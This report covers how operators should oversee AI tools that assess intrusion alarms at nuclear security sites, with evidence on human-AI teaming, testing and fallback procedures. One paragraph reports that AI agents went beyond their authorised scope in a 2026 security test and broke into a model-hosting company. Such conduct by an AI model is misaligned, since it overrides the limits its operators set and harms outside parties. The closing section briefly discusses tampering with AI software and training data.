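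| Independent information | A still picture that the software selected and cropped | The full recording, the live view and the sensor readings |
| Competence | No practice without the software's label for months | Regular practice on unlabelled alarms, with the answers afterwards |
| Authority to refuse | A "reject" button that needs a supervisor's code | A refusal that takes effect at once |
| No penalty | A weekly review of rejections only | The same review for approvals and rejections |

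This screen fails on all five, yet the site's records would show that a person approved every response. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, either to send guards or to dismiss the alarm, and 20 are wrong. A hurried operator rejects two of the wrong ones and ten of the right ones. The site then makes 28 wrong decisions, eight more than it would have made by following the software every time. A second operator, who has the full recording and time to watch it, rejects 15 of the wrong recommendations and five of the right ones, leaving ten wrong decisions.

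The hurried operator approves 98.8% of recommendations and the careful one 98%. A manager who looked only at approval rates could hardly tell them apart, and might even think the careful operator was less critical if a few rejections had gone the other way. To find out whether the oversight works, the site has to know which recommendations were wrong.

Penalties can undermine a screen that is otherwise well designed. If operators get into trouble for wrongly rejecting a recommendation but not for wrongly approving one, approving is always safer for them. Pressure can also lead operators to reject advice. The experienced workers in *Algorithm Augmented Work* did so because they felt more accountable for accepting it. In both cases, a fair reviewer would ask what the operator could have known at the time.

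*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning an active controller into a passive monitor, especially if society still holds that person responsible for the outcome. One-click approval puts operators in this position, since they sign off on the software's mistakes but can do little about them.

### When people and software do better together

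Even good oversight may not improve on the software. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 comparisons, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation.

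| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people alone did better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate. For classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are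 better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an operator does when deciding whether an alarm is real. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The benefit over people working alone may be smaller than it looks, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish such gains more readily than failures.

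The hurried operator's mistakes show why a pair can do worse than the software alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, describe each case by whether the person, the software and the final decision were right. If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, then:

gain over the software alone = software errors that the person corrects − correct software outputs that the person overturns

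The result is 2 − 10 = −8 for the hurried operator and 15 − 5 = +10 for the careful one. As software improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to overturn by mistake. In their seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which people corrected the software less because it had a large advantage over them. People and software could do better together despite some overreliance, as long as they tended to make different mistakes.

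This condition treats all errors as equally serious, which would be a mistake at a perimeter. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 events are real intrusions. An operator working alone reports 80% of the intrusions and 10% of the harmless events. The software reports 90% and 5%, and its errors are independent of the operator's.

| Who has to report an event | Intrusions reported, out of 10 | Harmless events reported | Overall accuracy |
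|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 8.0 | 999 | 90.0% |
| The software | 9.0 | 500 | 95.0% |
| Both | 7.2 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Either one | 9.8 | 1,449 | 85.5% |
| Nobody; the site dismisses everything | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |

Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both to agree can improve accuracy when real cases are rare. It does in this table, but the rule misses nearly three intrusions in ten, and the most accurate policy is to ignore every alarm. A site would have to decide how many harmless reports it will accept for each additional intrusion it detects. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly say of their own results that people may be worth including even when AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare and very serious errors. Their averages therefore don't show whether an alarm station needs an operator.

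Later work gives some reason for optimism. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most had given participants little chance to learn. The typical study had one session with 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. When people received explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its uncertainty range included zero.

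No study in the set compared people who got feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. But the result is a reason to tell operators what they got right after each staged intrusion, so that they get feedback as well as practice.

### Who should judge first?

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, people saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The evidence of losses therefore mostly concerns arrangements in which people see the AI's output before deciding. The alternatives are to have the person judge first, or to divide the cases between the person and the tool.

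When the person judges first, the tool cannot influence that judgement, so the two are more likely to make different mistakes. This matters because, as *From Text to Trust* (2025) explains, combining judgements from people and AI is less likely to help the more closely they agree. The paper recommends collecting trial data on both before choosing a method. As with vetting decisions, having the person judge first takes longer, so at a perimeter it suits alarms that might involve force better than a queue of alarms set off by rain.

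A tool that assesses alarms before the operator does can save time by putting the most worrying one at the top of the queue. Operators could keep some independence if the tool hid its label until they had watched the video and entered their own judgement. But they would still know that an alarm near the top was probably serious, and they would never see the events that the tool had discarded.

Dividing cases between people and software can combine the strengths of both only if someone knows in advance which cases the software will get wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and people recruited online. The tasks included answering factual questions and detecting deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to only 69.3% when cases went to people or the model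 according to how confident each was.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfectly sorting items between people and the model could have added almost nine percentage points to accuracy. The actual gain was 0.4 points, largely because the model's confidence was about as high on its wrong answers as on its right ones. Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not become significantly better at catching the model's errors.

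The sorting should work better with a tool whose confidence differs between right and wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were all 66% accurate and found that people gained more from those whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. A security site would need to show that its tool's confidence does this on the site's own alarms before using that confidence to decide which alarms an operator sees.

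A site can also divide the work by type of task, so it doesn't have to guess which cases the software will get wrong. For example, software could track a moving object across three cameras while the operator checks whether anyone authorised a crew to work there. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the idea is promising but largely untested.

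CAOE's *CHIMERAS* describes an Arizona State University project, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, that tests different sequences of human and AI decisions in face matching and baggage screening. Both tasks resemble work at a nuclear site's gate. The researchers plan to test airport staff as well as online participants, but have not yet reported results.

### What the authorities say, and the case for more automation

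The IAEA's clearest statement about people in nuclear security comes from a June 2023 article in its Bulletin, Hewes's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Change Information and Computer Security*. Hewes writes that using AI "as a replacement for a human is not feasible" and that physical protection, material accounting and direct measurements require human input. The article isn't binding, and "human input" could mean anything from a full assessment to one click. It is more useful for its reasoning, which is that AI depends on its training data, someone can manipulate it into giving false results, and staff may not be able to find out why it reached a conclusion.

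Hewes also argues for automation in computer security, where AI can watch a network around the clock, freeing staff for other work. He says that IAEA guidance helps facilities decide which processes AI can automate and which should keep human oversight, at least until the risks are better known. The IAEA's position therefore leaves room for more automation later. The agency's 2025 safeguards workshop was stricter and ruled out replacing inspectors.

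In 2024, the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI that covers security and safeguards as well as safety. Kraev (2024) reports in *Nuclear Regulators Call For ‘Right Balance Of Trust’ With Human Operators* that they consider the balance of trust between operators and AI essential to success. They didn't expect agreed AI-specific standards for the nuclear field soon and wanted existing nuclear standards adapted in the meantime. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't specify which decisions software may make in an alarm station.

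Newer guidance is mostly about running power plants. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, from September 2025, presents AI as a way to improve the industry's economics and efficiency. It also covers human factors, explainability and requirements that vary with risk. The IAEA notes that the guidance is expert opinion and not a consensus of its member states.

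Bye, who works at the Halden human-factors research project in Norway, says regulators are now embracing AI, which the industry would hardly discuss a few years ago. He believes people will always have a role in round-the-clock safety-related operations, because some of the designers' assumptions will turn out to be wrong. If a plant wants human oversight, he argues, it must build the person's role into the design from the start. He would also limit AI's inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it for one purpose and back it up with other systems. Bye is concerned with reactor control, but both recommendations would also suit an alarm station.

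The economic case for more automation is strong. A post that must be staffed at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees, so removing one post saves about five salaries. Software also doesn't get tired on night shifts. Moussa and colleagues list fewer human errors and relief from repetitive tasks among the benefits of automation. And if software is better than operators at judging alarms, the meta-analysis suggests that giving operators the final decision could make the results worse.

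The need for speed justifies less automation than it might seem to. If an operator needs 45 seconds to assess an alarm and the barriers delay an intruder long enough to leave four minutes to spare, automating the decision gains little. It gains more when a storm has set off a long queue of alarms, or when a site's barriers provide so little delay that the guards must leave at once. Even then, software can sort the queue or send the guards towards the zone where the alarm went off without deciding what they should do on arrival.

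The main argument against removing operators is that software can fail at every site at once. Copies of the same program will make the same mistake in the same conditions, while operators at different sites have different weaknesses. Bye asks whether AI will introduce such common failures in unforeseen ways. Someone who discovered a weakness at one site could exploit it at the others. A site that keeps operators for this reason has to keep them practised, which uses up some of the savings from automation.

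### Gates, patrols and weapons

Some security systems act on people directly, so before installing one, a site has to settle who makes the decisions and who is responsible for the result.

An access gate that wrongly refuses an employee causes a delay that a guard can sort out, but if it admits the wrong person, the site may not find out. A gate can therefore reasonably admit people automatically when their badge, identity check and place on the access list all match, and send everyone else to a guard. It shouldn't refuse someone because a model predicts that they are an insider. The official who approved the access list should answer for the names on it, the manager who accepted the gate should answer for its error rate, and guards should answer for the people they personally let in. Letting people out in an emergency is a safety decision, so security and safety managers need to agree on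 the rule for it in advance.

A patrol robot that only carries a camera gathers information, much like a fixed camera. A robot that can follow people, order them to stop or block their way needs stricter rules. A named supervisor should authorise those actions and be able to stop the robot, and the site should be responsible for any injury. The supervisor also needs enough time to oversee each robot. If each robot needs six minutes of attention an hour, ten robots fill the whole hour, and the supervisor cannot properly oversee any of them when two need help at the same time.

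METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI's agents went beyond their authorised scope in a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A site that lets an AI agent help run gates or patrols must therefore limit the agent's permissions through instructions and technical restrictions, such as not connecting it to the locks.

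A remotely operated weapon lets an officer fire from a protected room, but it doesn't require automating the decision to fire. The officer should keep making that decision, because nobody can undo a shot, and experiments with hotel reviews and bird pictures don't justify handing over a decision to use force. Software could still influence the decision earlier. If it labels a figure on the screen "hostile", an officer with two seconds to respond may end up approving the software's classification.

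Requiring two officers to agree helps only if they judge independently. If each wrongly approved 5% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly approve the same case 0.25% of the time. If both relied on the same wrong AI label, that rate could stay close to 5%. At least one officer should therefore see the live picture without the label and speak to the guards on the ground, who may know that the person in the picture is a colleague.

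An officer who fires should answer for that decision, judged by what they could see and had time to consider. The site's managers should answer for the choice of camera, the label and the number of screens to watch, because the officer didn't choose them. The authority that approved the rules for using force should answer for those rules. If the officer alone were held responsible, the managers would have little reason to fix a screen that made mistakes likely.

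Attackers may move too fast for an officer to judge. Bainbridge considered a similar problem in reactors, where some failures develop within seconds. She concluded that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A site cannot show that software reliably tells attackers from guards in a real assault, because there have been almost no real assaults to test it on. If a site's officers have too little time to decide, it should add barriers or guards to give them more.

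## How should such a tool be designed and tested before operators depend on it?

A site that leaves decisions about intruders to its operators has to test whether they still decide well when they use the software. Fleming and Williams note in *Incorporating the Role(s) of Human Actors in Complex System Design* that teams often leave human factors out when they compare designs, because they lack time, money or access to users.

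Human-systems engineering tries to prevent this by designing equipment, tasks, staffing and training together and judging them by how well they perform as a whole. For a new tool, the process starts with observing the existing work and continues after the site accepts the tool.

One example is a video tool for the 40-zone site with 80 harmless alarms a day. When a sensor fires, the tool analyses the recording, outlines whatever moved and labels it "person", "animal", "weather" or "unclear". It discards no alarms, so an operator still decides about each one.

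### Watching the work

Williams and Fleming (2022), in *Lab Talk*, describe observations and interviews at three sites where a security failure could do great harm. They talked to response leaders, administrators, ordinary employees, and the dispatchers who monitor alarms and send officers. Their questions included how people decide that an alarm is false and what they would add to the system with an unlimited budget.

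Software usually set each alarm's priority, but people coordinated the response and resolved the event largely by hand. The displays didn't match what dispatchers needed to know. Dispatchers kept paper notes on what they had learned from outside the alarm system and recorded each alarm's outcome in a separate system. Employees outside security sometimes disabled alarms that got in the way of their own work.

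If a crew has permission to mend the fence in zone 14, the video tool will correctly label every movement there as "person", and the operator will dismiss the alarms because of a handwritten note. Showing the day's work permits on the alarm screen might help more than a better classifier. The site also needs to link each alarm to its recorded outcome, or nobody can calculate how often the tool is right.

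### What operators need to know

The next step is to work out what information operators need to do the job. Speed (2019), in *Portable Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements*, did this at Sandia with a goal-directed task analysis, in which the analyst lists the goals of a job, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. Speed interviewed two former alarm-station operators and identified 85 pieces of information.

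One expert gave 78 of the 85 items one of the top two ratings on a five-point importance scale, and the other rated 55 that highly. No screen can make 78 items prominent, so Speed asked each expert for a top 15. The two lists shared only six items, including the alarm's exact location, its priority and signs that an officer was in distress. Two experts are a small sample, and one had worked mostly at a site where operators couldn't assess alarms by camera. A site designing its own tool should ask more than two of its operators, since any two may disagree this much.

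Even when experts agree on what information they need, designers still have to decide how to display it. In *Human Factors in Security*, Speed, Woo and colleagues describe two experts who both wanted to know where an alarm was and what type of sensor had raised it, so they could tell whether the alarms formed a path from the perimeter to whatever the site protects. A map that showed only the alarms' locations would fill up with points. If it also showed how long ago each alarm occurred, operators could see whether the alarms were scattered at random, as in rain, followed a wandering path, as with an animal, or headed inwards.

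Psychologists call this kind of understanding situation awareness and divide it into three levels. At the first level, the operator notices the alarm in zone 14. At the second, the operator understands that alarms in zone 14 and at the inner fence come from one person moving inwards. At the third, the operator predicts where that person will go next and sends guards there. Each level has its own errors. An operator can overlook an alarm, mistake a real intrusion for another nuisance alarm, or misjudge the intruder's speed and send guards to the wrong place.

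A label on one recording mainly supports the second level, and only for one alarm. To support the third level, the video tool would have to connect its labels across zones and times. Sandia's patent *Central alarm station interface for situation awareness* covers a method that looks for patterns in where and when alarms occur and assigns them a threat confidence level.

### Assumptions that proved wrong

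Speed and colleagues say that organisations often consider human testing unnecessary because they expect training or technology to deal with people's errors. Their work on the alarm interface showed why this is risky.

Deciding whether an alarm is real turned out to be one of the hardest parts of an operator's job, even though it is the kind of yes-or-no question that task analysts usually leave out as straightforward. The answer depends on the weather, the sensor's reliability, planned work and what happened just before the alarm, and a real intruder may be trying to stay hidden.

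The designers had also assumed that operators could classify every alarm as it arrived, as the site's procedures required. To check, the team asked the interface's lead developer to play the operator while an engineer set off an alarm about every five seconds. He quickly fell behind, partly because he had to go through a series of menus for each alarm. If the menus took 20 seconds per alarm (an invented figure), he would have classified 15 of the 60 alarms that arrived in five minutes. This was an informal trial with one person, but it exposed a problem that measuring the sensors' accuracy would not have revealed.

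Speed proposed two buttons instead. "Keep" would send an alarm to a second operator, who builds up the overall picture, while "defer" would put it in a queue to classify after the emergency. This would suit the video tool, but operators could get used to deferring everything labelled "animal", and a mislabelled intruder would then wait in the queue. The prototype should therefore limit how long an alarm can stay deferred, and the test should include an intruder mislabelled as an animal.

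Speed and colleagues argue that requiring operators to clear every alarm can make them worse at detecting threats as the share of harmless alarms rises. Their evidence comes from the letter search described earlier, in which the participants were student interns, so it justifies testing the requirement but not yet dropping it.

### People, computers and fences as one system

A task analysis covers what operators do, but their screen also depends on power, cables and computers that other departments maintain. When Sandia interviewed 29 of its experts about security, many complained that specialists work separately, with little contact between computer-security and physical-security staff. One expert said this separation is dangerous because adversaries don't divide their thinking by specialty.

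*Early Results from Applying a Multilayered Network Framework to Engineer Nuclear Security* (Williams, Birch and colleagues, 2021) describes a model meant to bring these specialties together. The model represents a security system as a network whose nodes are people and equipment, such as operators, guards, sensors, junction boxes and power supplies. Links such as cables and messages connect the nodes. The nodes belong to different layers, including one for people and one for digital systems, and links can cross between layers.

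In the model, a sensor has some probability of detecting a simulated intruder who comes within its range. The sensor needs power to report a detection, and the signal then travels through a junction box to the alarm station, where a person takes time to assess it. A missed intruder in the model can therefore be traced to a power failure or a slow assessment as well as to a poor sensor.

*Insights for Systems Security Engineering from Multilayer Network Models* (Williams, Birch and colleagues, 2021) applies a multilayer network model to a hypothetical site with ten sectors, 60 nodes and 216 links. It reports that the number of ignored alarms did not rise in proportion to false positives or assessment time. To see why, suppose the site has 40 sensors and two operators, and each sensor has a 5% chance of a false positive every ten time units. An alarm then arrives every five units on average.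 If each assessment takes ten units, the operators can just keep up. At 12 units they leave a sixth of the alarms unassessed, and at 20 units they leave half.

The experiment also showed that average assessment time can be a misleading measure of performance. It could drop sharply once operators began to ignore alarms, presumably because it counted only the alarms that somebody assessed. A manager who judged the video tool by this average might praise a shift for speed when its operators were ignoring alarms. The site should report the number of unassessed alarms beside the average.

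These results cannot predict performance at a real site. The times are in arbitrary units, and the two accounts differ on whether operators took the oldest or the newest alarm first, which would greatly affect waiting times. The model is more useful for deciding what to test. For example, if the network delivers a recording late, even an accurate video tool may miss the intruder and label a fox that arrived afterwards.

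Other researchers add human actions to existing simulations of attacks on plants. *Integrating Human Reliability Analysis With Dynamic Modeling of Physical Security Effectiveness* (2021), from Idaho National Laboratory, covers what people do, how long they take and the errors they make. Security forces make up nearly 20% of the workforce at several US nuclear plants, which gives owners a financial reason to want such models and regulators a reason to check how much the models overestimate human performance, if at all.

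### Goals for the operator and the tool together

Williams and Fleming judge an alarm station by how promptly it responds and how accurately it detects. An accurate but slow station suffers from what they call paralysis by analysis, while a fast but inaccurate one exhausts its guards with unnecessary call-outs. Setting a goal for only speed or only accuracy would encourage one of these failures.

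On the earlier route with twelve minutes of delay and guards eight minutes away, a decision after minute four comes too late. The site might therefore require operators using the video tool to report at least 95% of staged intrusions within one minute, with no more unnecessary call-outs than before. The site should set these figures before anyone sees a result, and measure how operators perform without the tool for comparison. A supplier's claim that the tool is 95% accurate wouldn't show that the site had met this goal, because that figure doesn't include the operator's performance.

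The first prototype doesn't need any AI. The designers can label 200 recorded alarms by hand, much as Sandia's researchers placed the boxes in the letter experiments, and watch how operators use the labels. If operators misread "unclear" as "harmless", changing the word at this stage takes almost no work. *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Woo and colleagues, 2018) recommends organising a screen around the operator's goals, showing how old each piece of information is, and automating only when necessary. The designers should also check that operators still read the zone number, since users of Sandia's voice assistant VAL overlooked wrong seal numbers when they had extra information about tampering.

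### Measuring trust

Speed and colleagues warn that asking operators whether they like an interface is not enough, because people often don't know how good their decisions are or what influences them. In its work with VAL, Sandia National Laboratories combined a questionnaire with records of behaviour and ratings of participants' confidence after each trial.

An invented example shows why the behaviour matters. Two groups of operators each judge 200 recordings that the video tool has labelled "person" or "no person", 180 of them correctly and 20 incorrectly.

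| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Labels accepted, out of 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Right labels accepted, out of 180 | 166 | 176 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 172 | 192 |

Both groups trust the tool equally and accept 90% of its labels, which matches its accuracy, but group A accepts 70% of the wrong labels and group B only 20%. A manager who saw only the trust and acceptance rates could easily conclude that both groups have calibrated trust. Group A would have made more correct decisions, 180 in total, by accepting every label.

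Response times help to explain such a difference, as they did in the letter experiments. Operators who accept wrong labels quickly probably need to replay more of the recordings, while those who take longer and still accept them may need a better picture or more training. Lower confidence ratings on wrong labels suggest that operators noticed something odd even when they accepted the label.

Testers should also calculate operators' sensitivity and response bias with and without the tool. If operators catch more intruders with the tool but their sensitivity hasn't changed, the tool has only made them more willing to report a threat, which the site could have achieved by changing its instructions.

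### A test that the tool could fail

The site can now test a working version of the tool in a simulator. Sandia National Laboratories' *CAS Simulator* copies a facility's own alarm screens and runs on a separate network without an internet connection. Its scenarios include loss of communications and a cyber attack. Sandia says the simulator costs less than tabletop exercises, but gives no figures on how well results in it predict performance in a real alarm station.

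Speed and colleagues propose that experienced operators work through the same events with both the old and new interfaces. Testers would record the operators' accuracy, their decision times, and which information they opened and in what order. Afterwards, the testers would ask the operators what they thought had happened, to find out how well they had understood the situation.

Testers should plant errors in the test, because a good tool makes too few of its own to show how well operators catch them. If the video tool labels 95% of intruders correctly, it will mislabel only two on average in 40 staged intrusions. Testers should add recordings of intruders labeled "animal" or "weather", but only in the simulator, since a false label in a working alarm station could hide a real intruder.

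Realistic base rates are harder to arrange. To include 100 intrusions at a rate of one in 1,000, the test would need 100,000 alarms, or 1,250 hours of work at 45 seconds each. A site can instead use a short test with many intrusions to measure how well operators distinguish people from animals, and a long test during ordinary shifts to see whether they become reluctant to report a threat. Over six months, the long test could include 100 unannounced intrusions among about 14,600 harmless alarms, or roughly one in 147. Someone must warn the response force so that armed guards don't mistake a tester for a real attacker.

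Average performance across all conditions can hide dangerously poor performance in one of them. In another invented example, operators report 98% of the intruders that the tool labels correctly but 40% of those it mislabels.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders the tool labels correctly | 95% | 80% |
| Intruders reported by operators alone | 90% | 90% |
| Intruders reported by operators with the tool | 95% | 86% |

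If half the staged intrusions took place at night, operators with the tool would report about 91% of all intrusions, slightly more than they do alone. The site might accept the tool on that basis, although it makes detection worse at night. The testers therefore have to give separate results for each condition, including rain, fog, a dirty lens and a camera that has failed completely.

Operators' condition also matters, because a half-hour session after breakfast is weak evidence of how they will perform at the end of a night shift. To study a similar question, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, had airport screeners view images for two hours instead of their usual 30 minutes. The alarm-station test should last as long as a normal watch, and some of it should take place at night with staff on the night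 rota.

The testers should also switch the tool off without warning during a simulated storm. Speed and colleagues suggest that automation leaves people with too little to do while it works, and that anxiety impairs their performance when it fails. The test should measure how long operators take to notice that the labels have stopped, and how many alarms go unassessed before they catch up.

### Finding people to test

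Online participants are cheap to recruit, and testing with them can quickly rule out a bad design. If most of them misread a label, operators may well misread it too. But a site can't use online results to predict how many errors its own staff will catch. In the letter experiments, two groups of online workers caught very different shares of the same tool's false positives, and trained guards could differ just as much from both groups.

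Williams and Fleming explain why researchers seldom test real security staff. Facilities hesitate to let outsiders watch their operations, some areas require a security clearance, and visits must fit around busy schedules. The most useful findings may also be too sensitive to publish. Williams and Fleming recommend written agreements about the limits of the research, anonymous data and backup visits. They also advise including a researcher without a clearance, because that keeps the conversation to information everyone can discuss.

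Access to operators is so limited that researchers shouldn't use up their time on a test that doesn't work. Speed and colleagues found that their simulated-perimeter experiment was too easy, and concluded that pilot testing is critical before involving professionals. A sensible order is to find confusing wording with online participants, try the full procedure on former guards or other security staff, and then bring in the site's own operators. A site that can't release its results could have an independent laboratory run the test and tell the regulator how many operators took part and whether they met the goal.

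### Running beside existing practice

If the tool passes in the simulator, the site can connect it to live cameras but hide its labels from operators. The operators work as usual, and the site later compares their decisions with the labels.

In 90 days, the site would collect about 7,200 harmless alarms. Suppose the tool and the operators disagree on 216. Reviewers should look at all 216 and at a random sample of the cases where the tool and the operators agree, because both can be wrong. If 300 randomly chosen agreements contain no errors, the site can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all the agreements are wrong, which could still be about 70 alarms.

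This period adds little safety risk and reveals problems that the designers didn't think to simulate, such as headlights on wet tarmac. But it includes almost no intruders unless the site stages some, and ninety days in summer don't test the tool in snow. It also can't show how the labels affect people, because nobody sees them. The site should follow it with a trial in which a few operators see the labels and a colleague independently checks their decisions.

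Someone other than the supplier should then compare the results with the goals. If the tool meets the goals only in some conditions, the site can limit its use to those conditions. In the example above, the site could show labels by day and hide them at night until the developer improves the tool.

### After acceptance

A tool will change after the site accepts it, and an update can introduce new errors even if it makes fewer overall. Suppose the old version mislabels 50 of 1,000 stored recordings and the update mislabels 40. If the old version labelled 25 of those 40 correctly, the tool will now make errors where operators have learned to trust it. The site should rerun the simulator test with the new errors, tell operators what has changed, and keep the old version in case it needs to switch back.

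Accuracy can also fall without an update as the site changes, which engineers call drift. New lighting, taller grass or a replacement camera can make recordings look different from those the tool learned from. Weekly tests of all 40 zones would help to detect drift. If the tool normally mislabels 5% of staged intruders, it should make about two errors a week, and six or more would happen by chance only about one week in 70. Staff would have to run some tests after dark, because daylight tests won't reveal that the tool has got worse at night.

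Logs of overrides, the cases in which operators reject the tool's label, are useful only if they also record what actually caused each alarm. They should also give the software version, the label, the operator's decision and how long the decision took. If operators go from overriding 4% of "animal" labels to overriding 1%, the tool may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking. Staged intrusions can show which, because the cause of the alarm is known in advance.

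The site also needs a fallback procedure covering who can switch the tool off, how operators will then order the queue, and when to call in another operator. The procedure should set a deadline for repairs, since guards at Y-12 worked for months with substitute measures that may have made them complacent. The fallback depends on operators keeping their skill at assessing alarms without the tool. If they reported 90% of staged intrusions before the tool was introduced but now report only 80% with its labels off, the fallback is weaker than it was and they need more practice on unlabelled alarms.

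### When the software itself may be compromised

The results of all these tests hold only if the alarm station runs the same software the site tested. If somebody has altered the software or its data, the measured accuracy no longer applies, and the operator can't tell from the label. Computer security therefore affects how much an operator should trust the tool.

Nuclear sites already separate important systems from their office networks. NDTV's *Growing AI Adoption Risks Nuke Plant Cyberattacks* describes the 2019 intrusion at India's Kudankulam plant, which reached the administrative network but left the isolated control systems unaffected. Isolation would protect a video tool too, but its training data and updates still come from elsewhere, so the site has to establish their source and check that nobody has changed them on the way.

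In April 2025, the IAEA approved a research project on the computer security of AI applications for nuclear technologies. The project will develop ways to find and reduce weaknesses in AI systems, including manipulated data and unverifiable training data, and aims to make facilities and countries "informed consumers" of the technology, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025). The IAEA's project page lists the work as new and still at the stage of collecting or evaluating proposals. Proposals were due by 30 November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*, so as of October 2026 any research would have been under way for less than a year. A site that buys a tool now will have to rely on existing computer-security rules and its own tests.

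Meanwhile, the threat is changing. VCDNP (2026), a nonproliferation centre in Vienna, reports that a panel at the IAEA's 2026 conference on computer security discussed new AI models capable of advanced vulnerability detection. Such models can help both defenders and attackers find weaknesses.

Operators should stop relying on the tool's labels well before anyone proves that someone has tampered with it. Suppose the tool normally mislabels 5% of intruders, but would mislabel all of them after an attack on its software. If a computer-security alert means a 10% chance of such an attack, the chance of mislabeling an intruder rises from 5% to 14.5%. The computer-security team may know about the alert hours before the alarm station does, so the site should give that team authority to switch off the labels immediately, and rehearse the call with operators on shift.
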